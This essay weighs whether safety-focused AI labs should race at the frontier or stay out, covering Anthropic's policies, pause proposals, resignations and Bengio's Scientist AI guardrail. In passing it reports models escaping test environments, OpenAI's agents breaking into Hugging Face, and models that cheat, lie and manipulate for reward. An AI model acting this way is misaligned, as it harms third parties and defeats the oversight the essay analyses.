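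Competitors can also copy a lab that lowers its standards. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. That gave any competitor that had matched the commitment less reason to keep it.

A second case came in September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. OpenAI promised the same. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Amodei points out that the Accord recommends steps similar to his. But again there was a common cause. That summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models broke out of test environments and into real computer systems (Fortune, 2026),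 so OpenAI had good reasons of its own to want outside evaluators.

### Recruits and customers

Of the ways a lab can raise standards at other companies, Amodei describes competition for staff in the most detail. Many of the people Anthropic hires choose it because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If researchers are scarce, a competitor may adopt a safety practice to keep hiring, whatever its executives think about the danger.

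This is plausible, but the evidence is Amodei's observation of thousands of candidates, and he doesn't identify the practices or the companies that adopted them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, leading the other company to overestimate how much recruits care. He still thinks the effects are usually good. For a while, a competitor that wrongly believed safety attracts staff would be just as likely to adopt safety practices as if the belief were true.

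Staff can also report that the strategy is failing. Jacob Coxon did research at both OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, so he saw both sides of the competition that is supposed to raise standards. After resigning in September 2026, he wrote that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. This is one person's account, though, and Amodei, who has also described the competition, has far more to lose by agreeing with it.

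The evidence on customers is weaker. According to Mint's *The dark horse of AI labs*, business customers brought in 80% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and the company kept testing its products for safety when competitors were about to release theirs. Safety testing therefore did not prevent commercial success, but it is unclear whether it helped, since Mint attributes much of the demand to programmers, who liked Claude 4 for writing code. If customers buy Claude because it codes well, competitors will respond by making their own models better at coding.

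Customers may sometimes reward a lab for standing on principle. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, an unsigned digest, repeats an Axios report that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company refused demands from the Pentagon. But the new users may simply have heard of Claude for the first time. Competitors would feel pressure only if customers kept choosing the safer product after the news had passed.

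### Standing with lawmakers

A voluntary policy binds only the companies that want it, and they can change it, while a law can also bind companies that don't. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains why Anthropic first asked for transparency. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have been useless. The company therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Lawmakers could later use that evidence to write stricter rules. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and then Illinois's SB 315 in early 2026.

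This is the furthest any of the practices has spread. The law came to require what the leading companies had been publishing by choice, even from companies that would not have published it. Anthropic also has a record of taking the less convenient side. The White House wanted a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Anthropic called "too blunt". After the moratorium failed, the company endorsed a major Californian bill. According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, responded by accusing Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" in a strategy of regulatory capture, meaning that it wanted to shape the rules for its own benefit. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, considers this a convenient argument for people who want AI to develop faster.

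It is harder to say how much difference Anthropic made to SB 53. Amodei says that the company played a key role, but also that many parties had a say in the bill and that Anthropic was not the limiting factor in its strength. A frontier developer's support probably helped, if only by making it harder for other companies to claim that nobody could comply. But the law might have passed without that support, and by Amodei's account the company argued for a stronger version and didn't get it.

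Anthropic's position in Washington has been mixed. By September 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted the company after a dispute over the military use of its models, and Anthropic was suing. When Amodei published his first essay on pacing, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax. Yet that same week senior officials met Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, to discuss AI safety, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Advisers Meet With Anthropic Executive Over AI Safety*. Officials have to deal with a company whose models matter to national security, and they could more easily ignore a research institute with the same views.

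A company with influence can also use it to ask for too little. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill to a few congressional offices, and it leaked in the autumn of 2026. The bill would have replaced parts of state law with federal rules. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, defended the draft as a starting point for discussion and promised to revise it. He wrote that federal law should override state law only narrowly, in exchange for a generally stronger national standard. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, judged the draft weaker on balance than an existing federal proposal. He was especially worried that lawmakers would treat the most safety-focused company's opening offer as the most anyone could reasonably demand. In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should be mainly a floor and that states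 should be free to go further in most areas.

### The "second place" remark

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had finished training the first Claude but decided not to release it because Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME estimates that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

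The episode is a rare test of what one careful company can do by holding back, and the result is ambiguous. Commenters on the core views credited Anthropic for its restraint. One of them, however, guessed, with only about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had built ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If so, Anthropic sped up the field by building Claude, even though it hadn't released the model to the public. Another commenter replied that releasing ChatGPT was OpenAI's choice, whatever pressure it felt.

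Yet another reported that an Anthropic employee had described a compromise in which the company would stay near the front to keep its research relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. Whether or not that was ever company policy, it had ended by March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model then available to the public.

Anthropic has since come close to saying that safety work requires being in the lead. On the day of the White House Accord, Amodei told reporters that with cooperation "we can win safe", according to NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026). In a list of complaints reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin attributes to Anthropic the comment, made after the signing, that "you can’t do safety from second place", but he doesn't name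 the speaker.

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better but defended the reasoning behind it, writing that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. He was more careful a month later, writing in a footnote to the November essay that, contrary to a common assumption, the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. In December, Mowshowitz cited this as a reason not to push for first place.

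Anthropic's history supports the footnote better than the remark. When OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed its scaling policy, Anthropic was the smallest, youngest and least well-funded of the frontier labs. Its influence then came from having written a usable policy and from a reputation for caution, which it had earned partly by withholding Claude.

Even if leading does increase a lab's influence, it may not be worthwhile. In the following example, the practices halve the risk at any company that fully adopts them, and the risk without the lab is again 20%.

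| Lab's position | Rivals' adoption (q) | Risk added by speeding up the field (s) | Risk if a rival finishes first (r1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 10% | 0 points | 19% |
| Close second | 50% | 2 points | 17% |
| In the lead | 60% | 5 points | 19% |
| In the lead, with far more influence | 90% | 5 points | 16% |

*Illustrative figures.*

The lab persuades more people when it leads than when it is second, but in the third row it does less good by leading, because the harm from the extra speed outweighs the benefit of the extra copying. In the fourth row, its influence is large enough to make up for the speed. Amodei believes Anthropic's record puts it in something like the last row, but his evidence is mostly about influence. To justify leading, he would also need to estimate how much Anthropic has sped up everyone else. The table leaves out the leader's better chance of finishing first.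 This is a further benefit if its system is safe, but a lab that relies on it is again arguing that it should win.

### Whether the copied practices are good enough

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic's standards, the "top" of the race to the top, are still woefully inadequate, and this would remain true even if Anthropic persuaded everybody. In his view, Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better practice, and drawing competitors into both. That is worthwhile only if the better practices remove most of the danger. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to believe competent operation and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

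Some people at Anthropic doubt that current methods can reliably align AI systems. In September 2026 a researcher there named Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that nobody yet has a reliable way to do this, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as quoted by Fortune (2026). If so, other companies could copy everything Anthropic knows and still be unable to align their systems reliably.

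The rules produced by the process show that a widely shared standard can still miss the problem. Anthropic took the risk threshold in its draft bill from existing Californian law. Mowshowitz points out that it required a billion dollars in damage or 50 deaths, so it would not have covered the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Accord is looser still. A former member of the US committee that reviews foreign investment writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" have certain controls. He or she adds that a government lawyer would strike both words from a binding agreement. The signatories make only one firm promise, which is to meet regularly to set standards.

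Weak standards can also do harm by reassuring people. When every leading company has a safety policy and a signed accord, a legislator may reasonably conclude that someone is dealing with the problem. If the policies don't work, the public would have been better informed had the companies openly had none. A weak federal law could do further harm by displacing stronger state laws.

Anthropic's best reply is that standards can rise. Amodei presented transparency laws as a first stage, to be followed by stricter ones once the risks were clearer. In June 2026 he said that time had come and asked for rules patterned on aviation safety, with mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta signed the Accord, likewise called it a start. Mowshowitz considered one measure in Anthropic's draft bill a big improvement because it would let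 a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its public release.

The reply depends on standards rising faster than the danger, and Amodei is not confident that they will. He wrote in June that the early government measures were at least a year behind AI's progress. The reply also depends on someone noticing when a standard has failed. Embedded evaluators might notice if they are independent, but Cimino concedes that Anthropic is still working out how to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but for now the company itself would decide whether that was true.

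Competitors can easily copy a document, so the spread of policies was never a demanding test of whether they would follow Anthropic when doing so set them back. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training on its next flagship model by six weeks, to January 2027, to improve its safeguards. This is a harder test, because a competitor would have to give up six weeks of its own to match it.

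## The view that a safety-focused lab should stay out of the race

Some people who have studied the danger for decades think no developer is anywhere near ready to build superintelligence, so delaying a training run by six weeks to improve its safeguards wouldn't make a real difference. They think a lab that takes the danger seriously should stop building and say why. Others would let the lab keep doing technical work, but on safer kinds of AI or on models a step behind the best, so that it doesn't add to the race.

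### The claim that no builder is safe enough

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that one talented group might protect everybody by building safe AI first. He no longer believes any group can. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any company or country builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

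Their argument begins with how developers make AI systems. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they can't tell from those numbers what goals it has acquired. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training. Evolution, for example, selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but they acquired a taste for sugar that people now satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners. A superintelligence whose goals missed the target in a similar way would use the world for its own purposes, and we wouldn't survive that, even if it didn't hate us.

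The argument also depends on there being no second try. Engineers usually make things reliable by watching them fail. A careful lab can do this with weak systems, but it then has to infer from them how a system that could overpower humanity will behave. If the inference is wrong, nobody is left to correct it. A careful lab would run more tests than a careless one but would still rely on the same inference.

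Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is less pessimistic but describes a similar problem. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A careful lab could therefore penalise all the misconduct it finds and still end up with a model whose remaining misconduct is too subtle to detect.

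Senior people at the labs concede part of the claim. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him alongside Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

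These statements show that nobody is ready now, but they don't show that a careful builder would be as dangerous as a careless one. Christiano's estimates suggest otherwise. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and hopes they will do better than that. He considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies, but evidently thinks it depends on what developers and governments do.

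In the entry comparison, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim means that rs, the risk if the lab wins, is close to r1, the risk if a rival wins. In the earlier example, the risk is 20% if the lab stays out and 25% if it enters and a rival wins. When the lab's own victory carried a risk of 10%, it needed a one in three chance of winning for entry to break even. If its victory carries a risk of 19%, it needs a five in six chance, and at 20% even certain victory leaves the risk no lower than if the lab had stayed out. Yudkowsky and Soares think that all these risks are close to 100%, so it hardly matters who wins.

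MIRI's members want governments to ban building superintelligence everywhere. Seth Herd, an outsider who found this strategy baffling until he studied MIRI's arguments, explains that they put the chance of doom at around 99%. They know that a campaign to shut down all such research will probably fail, but they think every other strategy is worse.

### The dispute over stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued against asking careful developers to stop on their own. His post, *Against SURA*, takes its title from his name for the idea, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In the definition that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his reply, SURA requires companies that care about alignment to stop even if others do not. Under this definition, their employees should also quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their company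 is better than its competitors. Countries that care about alignment should ban or restrict AI even if others, such as China, do not.

Alexander also wants AI development to pause. His "Plan A" is a global pause, and his "Plan C" is the fallback if there isn't one. Under Plan C, as Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the companies that take alignment seriously widen their lead over those that don't. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, the leading companies agree among themselves to pause. They then put all their effort into making one AI safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

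In Zvi's summary, Alexander thinks Plan A is best but probably won't happen, so Plan C works in many of the futures where humanity survives. But Plan C needs companies full of people who care about alignment, and if those companies close and those people leave, the race continues without them. Zvi thinks Alexander's strongest point is the need to prepare for both plans. He replies that the effect of everyone leaving is a poor guide to the effect of a few people leaving, and he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C on balance, though he is unsure. He also denies Alexander's claim that people worried about AI have reached a consensus for SURA.

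The day after Zvi's reply, Geoffrey Irving objected in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a frontier lab announces that it has stopped capability research, defines the pause however suits its own teams, and moves the affected staff to alignment and products. If the other developers don't follow, it starts training again. The lab would then have lost part of its lead but kept its people, models and revenue.

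Alexander might answer that a lab could more easily promise to pause if the others pause too. Irving doubts this, because to keep the promise a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and why, and companies seldom do that. His own plan has some of the same difficulty, since the lab must eventually judge whether its pause is affecting the others, but it can start the pause before making that judgement.

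The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how AI may develop, proposes something similar for a whole country. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China is determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than any American lead.

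A pause could also last too long and deprive people of the benefits of AI. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear hard to understand. She compares it to someone on fire who won't let anybody put out the flames in case they never get warm again. If the technology is so valuable, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it. This is a good answer to the fear of a permanent halt, but a weaker one for someone who is ill now and might have been cured by a few more years of progress. Grace, though, thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little.

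Vitalik, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that Plan C is in practice the same as the plan of people who openly want their own side to dominate. Supporters of both plans say that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that we should therefore build it first. In reply to Alexander, he cites one of Alexander's own old essays, which argued for preferring methods such as logical debate, which favour whoever is right, to methods such as violence, which work equally well for everyone. Racing is a method of the second kind, since anyone can do it and believe that they are the good guys.

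Alexander answered with analogies, which Pace (2026) reprints in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons by treaty, but wouldn't want one country to give them up while its enemies kept theirs. Similarly, he wants a mutual pause on AI first, and failing that, a pause among the companies most concerned with alignment. If attempts at both fail, he sees no reason to press the better side to give up.

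Ben Pace offers different analogies. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia is arming to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest it too. In another, two countries race to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, one of them to stop the other.

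The two sets of analogies differ in what happens if the better side wins. A Ukrainian victory doesn't endanger Ukraine, but the weapons in Pace's nuclear example threaten everyone no matter who holds them, as superintelligence would if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. The analogies can't settle whether a careful lab's victory would be safe, because an answer is built into each of them. Pace's examples also include a government able to stop both sides, whereas Alexander is asking what to do when nobody can.

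### What separates the two sides

Alexander wrote that a really good version of Plan C had a more than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander then explained his number in the exchange, which Zvi reprints. He puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%, and he took the risk under a really good Plan C to be a little less than half that, because that world would be much better than the one he expects.

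Alexander's 90% is therefore a guess about a plan that goes unusually well. He derived it from his general outlook and didn't estimate what researchers could accomplish in six to twelve months, which is what Habryka doubts.

For Plan C to work, ordinary fixes, none of them a full solution, must keep AI systems well behaved until those systems can take over alignment research. The systems must then do that research well and stay aligned as they grow more capable. Zvi thinks this might be possible, though he rejects one of Alexander's reasons for optimism, that models inherit some virtue by learning to imitate people. Yudkowsky thinks alignment means hitting a very precise target on the first attempt, and that AI systems asked to do the research would miss something essential. Zvi, in *The Curve Bends You*, is closer to Yudkowsky on this point. He calls alignment one of the hardest things for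 an AI to get right even if it means well, and warns that each generation of systems would amplify the mistakes of the last.

Zvi sees two further ways for the plan to fail. The labs might carry out a workable method badly, which he thinks very likely at their present standard. Or they might align the systems and then use them in a way that still ends in disaster. Suppose the plan needs four things to go right independently: the early fixes, the automated research, the execution and the use afterwards. For the plan to have a 90% chance of working, each needs a chance of a little over 97%. If each has an 80% chance, the plan's chance is about 40%. The steps probably aren't independent, since a competent lab is more likely to get all of them right, but people who see alignment as a chain of difficult steps will find 90% very high.

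These assumptions also determine how much good stopping must do to be the better choice. Suppose a lab with a 40% chance of winning is choosing between entering the race and publicly stopping. Stopping helps if it makes a general halt to dangerous AI more likely.

| | Safe AI far out of reach | Safe AI within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the lab stays out and nobody halts (r0) | 90% | 25% |
| Risk if the lab enters and wins (rs) | 88% | 10% |
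| Risk if the lab enters and a rival wins (r1) | 91% | 27% |
| Risk after a general halt | 10% | 5% |
| Reduction in risk from entry | 0.2 points | 4.8 points |
| Rise in the chance of a halt that would do as much good | 0.25 points | 24 points |

*Illustrative figures.*

If safe AI is far out of reach, the lab should stop even if this makes a halt only one percentage point more likely. But stopping would give up most of the good the lab could have done if safe AI is within reach. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely should want the lab to stop if that raises the chance of a halt by more than about five percentage points. It is hard to say whether one lab could have that much effect, but people who agree on the answer may still disagree about stopping because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

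### The resignations

SURA also asks individual employees to quit, and some have. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 rather than contribute to what he considers a race with OpenAI to build systems that will be difficult, if not impossible, to control. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Zvi, he later pledged to donate his equity, so critics can't easily say he still profits from the race.

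Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google DeepMind, where his team was developing chips that would make AI much faster and lower its cost. In a statement that Zvi reprints, he says that he enjoyed the work and loved the people but had to quit because AI was already progressing too fast. An alignment researcher can hope that staying makes the product safer, but O'Callahan would have had more trouble arguing that, since faster chips mainly bring powerful AI sooner.

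The clearest effect of Coxon's resignation was that it prompted Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, to publish a post supporting him and estimating that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. Hubinger was much more senior than Coxon and stayed at the company.

The effect on the public is harder to isolate. Around that time, the pollster David Shor reported that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in a week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came through the room asking questions. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI, one senator asked whether they should simply make recursive self-improvement illegal.

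Coxon's resignation, which Zvi calls the tipping point, was one of several events at the time. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and according to one viewer of the Senate hearing, the senators knew that incident in detail. OpenAI had also just released GPT-6 Astra. Elsewhere Zvi credits the attack, Coxon and surrounding events together. Representative Greg Casar already worried about extinction after reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The resignation probably gave people a person to associate with a frightening summer, but nobody can say how much would have happened without it.

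Alexander later suggested another course for employees who want to slow AI development, in the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*. The post argues that skilled AI researchers are so scarce that a company would have to negotiate if a dozen of its best threatened to leave. They could demand protection for whistleblowers or refuse to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor. If their company replied that a competitor would build it anyway, they could ask employees there to strike too, since American competition law restricts agreements between unions less than agreements between companies.

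An employee who resigns can use that leverage only once, whereas an organised group can threaten to leave many times. But employers have to believe the threat, and resignations such as Coxon's help convince them. The two tactics may therefore support each other more than it appears from the argument over SURA.

Leaving a lab also does little to slow the race if those who leave then start another. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence both began when people left OpenAI. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' post, mocks this pattern by urging worried staff to leave and found a safer lab with a non-profit board that can dismiss the chief executive, which is how OpenAI was set up.

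### Building safer kinds of system

A researcher who leaves the race but still wants to work on AI could choose projects using a principle from Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Bostrom doubted that people could prevent a feasible technology for ever, but thought they could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He therefore recommended *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, this would mean having vaccines, protective equipment and sensors before many people can make biological weapons.

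Applied to AI, Bostrom's principle favours work on security, monitoring and interpretability over work that makes models more capable. But some work, such as RLHF, both improves safety and makes models more capable. Someone applying the principle then has to judge which effect is larger, and that may be clear only years later.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, wants people to build a different kind of AI. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with about $30 million. Its main project is "Scientist AI", which Bengio and colleagues described earlier that year in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that the danger comes from combining intelligence with goals and the ability to act on them, as AI agents do. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals of its own and very little ability to act.

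The Scientist AI design has two parts. One is a world model that proposes theories to explain its data and gives each a probability. The other answers questions using those theories, weighted by probability. If several theories fit the data but lead to different answers, the system should report its uncertainty instead of choosing one answer. It would also treat a sentence in its data as evidence that someone wrote it, not that it is true. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, so it may pick up people's goals and their habit of saying what others want to hear. Scientist AI would instead try to explain why people wrote what they did.

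Bengio and colleagues propose using the system to help with scientific research, including AI safety research, and as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. The guardrail therefore wouldn't need to have the goal of preventing harm.

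The guardrail may fail to recognise harm in a complicated plan, or in one that an agent has designed to look harmless. Someone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out its answers. And training may give the system goals that its designers didn't intend it to have, which is Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about every other kind of AI. The 2025 paper sets out a design and a research plan, but it doesn't show that such a system would be as capable as the best agents, or that it would remain safe if it were.

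### Working a step behind the frontier

A lab can also build ordinary models but keep them less capable than the best. Anthropic objects that researchers who use weak models may study the wrong problems. But a model that was at the frontier a year ago isn't weak, and it might well be enough for work like Hubinger's experiment with a hidden goal. Some research depends even less on capable models. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano leads, is developing a theoretical approach to alignment in case present methods fail completely.

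The lab would learn later than the leader about any problem that appears first in the most capable models. If the lab were six months behind, the leader's customers might have been exposed to the problem for six months before the lab could reproduce it. Outside researchers with access to the leading models could shorten that delay, but they would need the leader's permission. The lab would probably also earn less and attract fewer of the best researchers.

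A safety-focused lab could influence the leaders from second place, as Amodei concedes in the footnote that Mowshowitz cites. But a lab close behind may still make the leader hurry. Irving's conditional pause would deliberately put a leading lab in this position, because the lab would keep selling products and studying alignment while others moved ahead.

### A safe system that nobody uses

Even if LawZero succeeds and Scientist AI is safe, companies will still want agents that can write software, run errands and do research without someone approving each step. If they choose those agents over a system that only answers questions, the dangerous systems will remain in use and the safe one won't prevent the harm they cause. The same objection applies to a lab that stays a step behind the most advanced developers, because it may lose customers to labs with more capable models. People who favour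 entry consider this objection decisive, because they think a safe system reduces the danger only if it replaces a dangerous one.

Bengio's guardrail is an answer to this, since companies could keep their agents and add the guardrail. Some customers would have a reason to pay for it, such as a bank that wants an agent to move money without losing any. Governments could require everyone else to use it. A working guardrail would make such a rule easier to pass, because companies could no longer say that nobody knows how to comply.

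A lab that stays out of the race also has less harm to make up for. In the earlier table, a lab far behind the frontier had done nothing to speed up the field, so it reduced the risk from 20% to 19% even though its rivals adopted only a tenth of its practices. If a law made every developer adopt all of them, the risk would fall to 10%.

But when Bengio launched LawZero, he said the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agents it checks. He planned to show that the method works on openly available models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale. LawZero would then have one of the most capable AI systems in the world, and it would have to keep anyone from turning that system into an agent.

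## Whether others would build it anyway, and whether that would justify building it

A safety-focused lab that stays out of the race gives up whatever good it might have done at the frontier. People who favour entry think the lab gets nothing in return, because somebody else will build powerful AI anyway. Someone probably will build it eventually, unless governments prevent it. But the case for entry depends on the stronger claim that, without this lab, someone else would build it about as soon and at least as dangerously.

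The difference matters in the entry comparison, where the risk was 20% if the lab stayed out, 25% if it entered and a rival won, and 10% if it entered and won. The lab therefore needed a one in three chance of winning. Suppose the lab's absence would delay powerful AI by a year, and safety researchers could use that year to reduce the risk from 20% to 16%. The lab would then need a 60% chance of winning, even though someone would still eventually build powerful AI if it stayed out.

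### How soon someone else would build it

If one leading American lab closed, the others would soon reach its level. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in his November 2026 essay that the leading American labs are usually at most a few months apart and usually lead Chinese models by no more than six to twelve months. The technology writer Alberto thought in September that only OpenAI and Anthropic were at the frontier and that the rest would struggle to catch up. Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, so he may have undercounted the labs at the frontier.

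Chinese developers also publish many of the best open models, which anyone can download and run. These models would remain available even if their developers shut down, and governments could not easily recall them.

But the followers' speed depends partly on the leaders. Amodei wants the United States to stop Chinese companies from cheaply copying frontier models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. He also wants better protection against the theft of models. If copying is common enough to need such measures, the followers' lag of six to twelve months would probably grow once there was nothing new to copy. Defenders of entry seldom mention this, though it weakens their claim that others would build powerful AI just as quickly anyway.

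The hardware comes from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could slow almost every developer by controlling these companies' sales, although China is building its own chip industry and nobody can easily disable the chips already installed.

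| Who stops | Who reaches the same level next | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| One leading American lab | Another American lab | Usually a few months at most |
| All the American labs | A Chinese developer | Six to twelve months, longer if it relied on copying |
| Everyone with a large stock of advanced chips | Nobody, while the agreement holds | Unknown, possibly years |

*The first two delays follow from Amodei's estimates of how far apart developers are.*

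The claim that advanced AI would arrive at about the same time anyway is strong if one lab stops building it, weaker if a country stops and weakest if everyone stops. The claim that the AI would then be more dangerous needs a separate argument. Another safety-focused lab would probably replace any that left, so American labs that call the alternative worse often mean China.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he finds the grave danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, how long the lead would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when energy, manufacturing and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI is powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant, it is unclear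 why the United States would still control it. A Chinese lead might still be worse than an American one, especially for political freedom. But if the main danger is losing control of the system, the developer's nationality matters much less than whether anyone has solved alignment.

### Whether the developers could slow down together

Dave Karpf denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that technology follows money and that regulation changes which uses make money. In 2026, many of the people building AI asked for something like regulation.

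On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, so that a slowdown would be possible "if it ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

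The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. By the first evening, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, according to a count that used staff numbers from LinkedIn and is reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

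Signing the statement committed nobody to anything. Soares, MIRI's president, thought the wording far too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and the engineers would look bad if they began by praising its potential for better commutes. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger language but thinks the vagueness was deliberate and right, because it let people who disagree about how bad things are sign the same statement. The statement is good evidence that senior people at rival labs want the option of slowing down, but poor evidence that they would use it.

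Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that current models are informative enough to make an extra year or two for alignment research very valuable. In 2023, he writes, he saw little point in a pause because researchers could not have done much with the extra time. He compares studying alignment on that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He also thought time was running out, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

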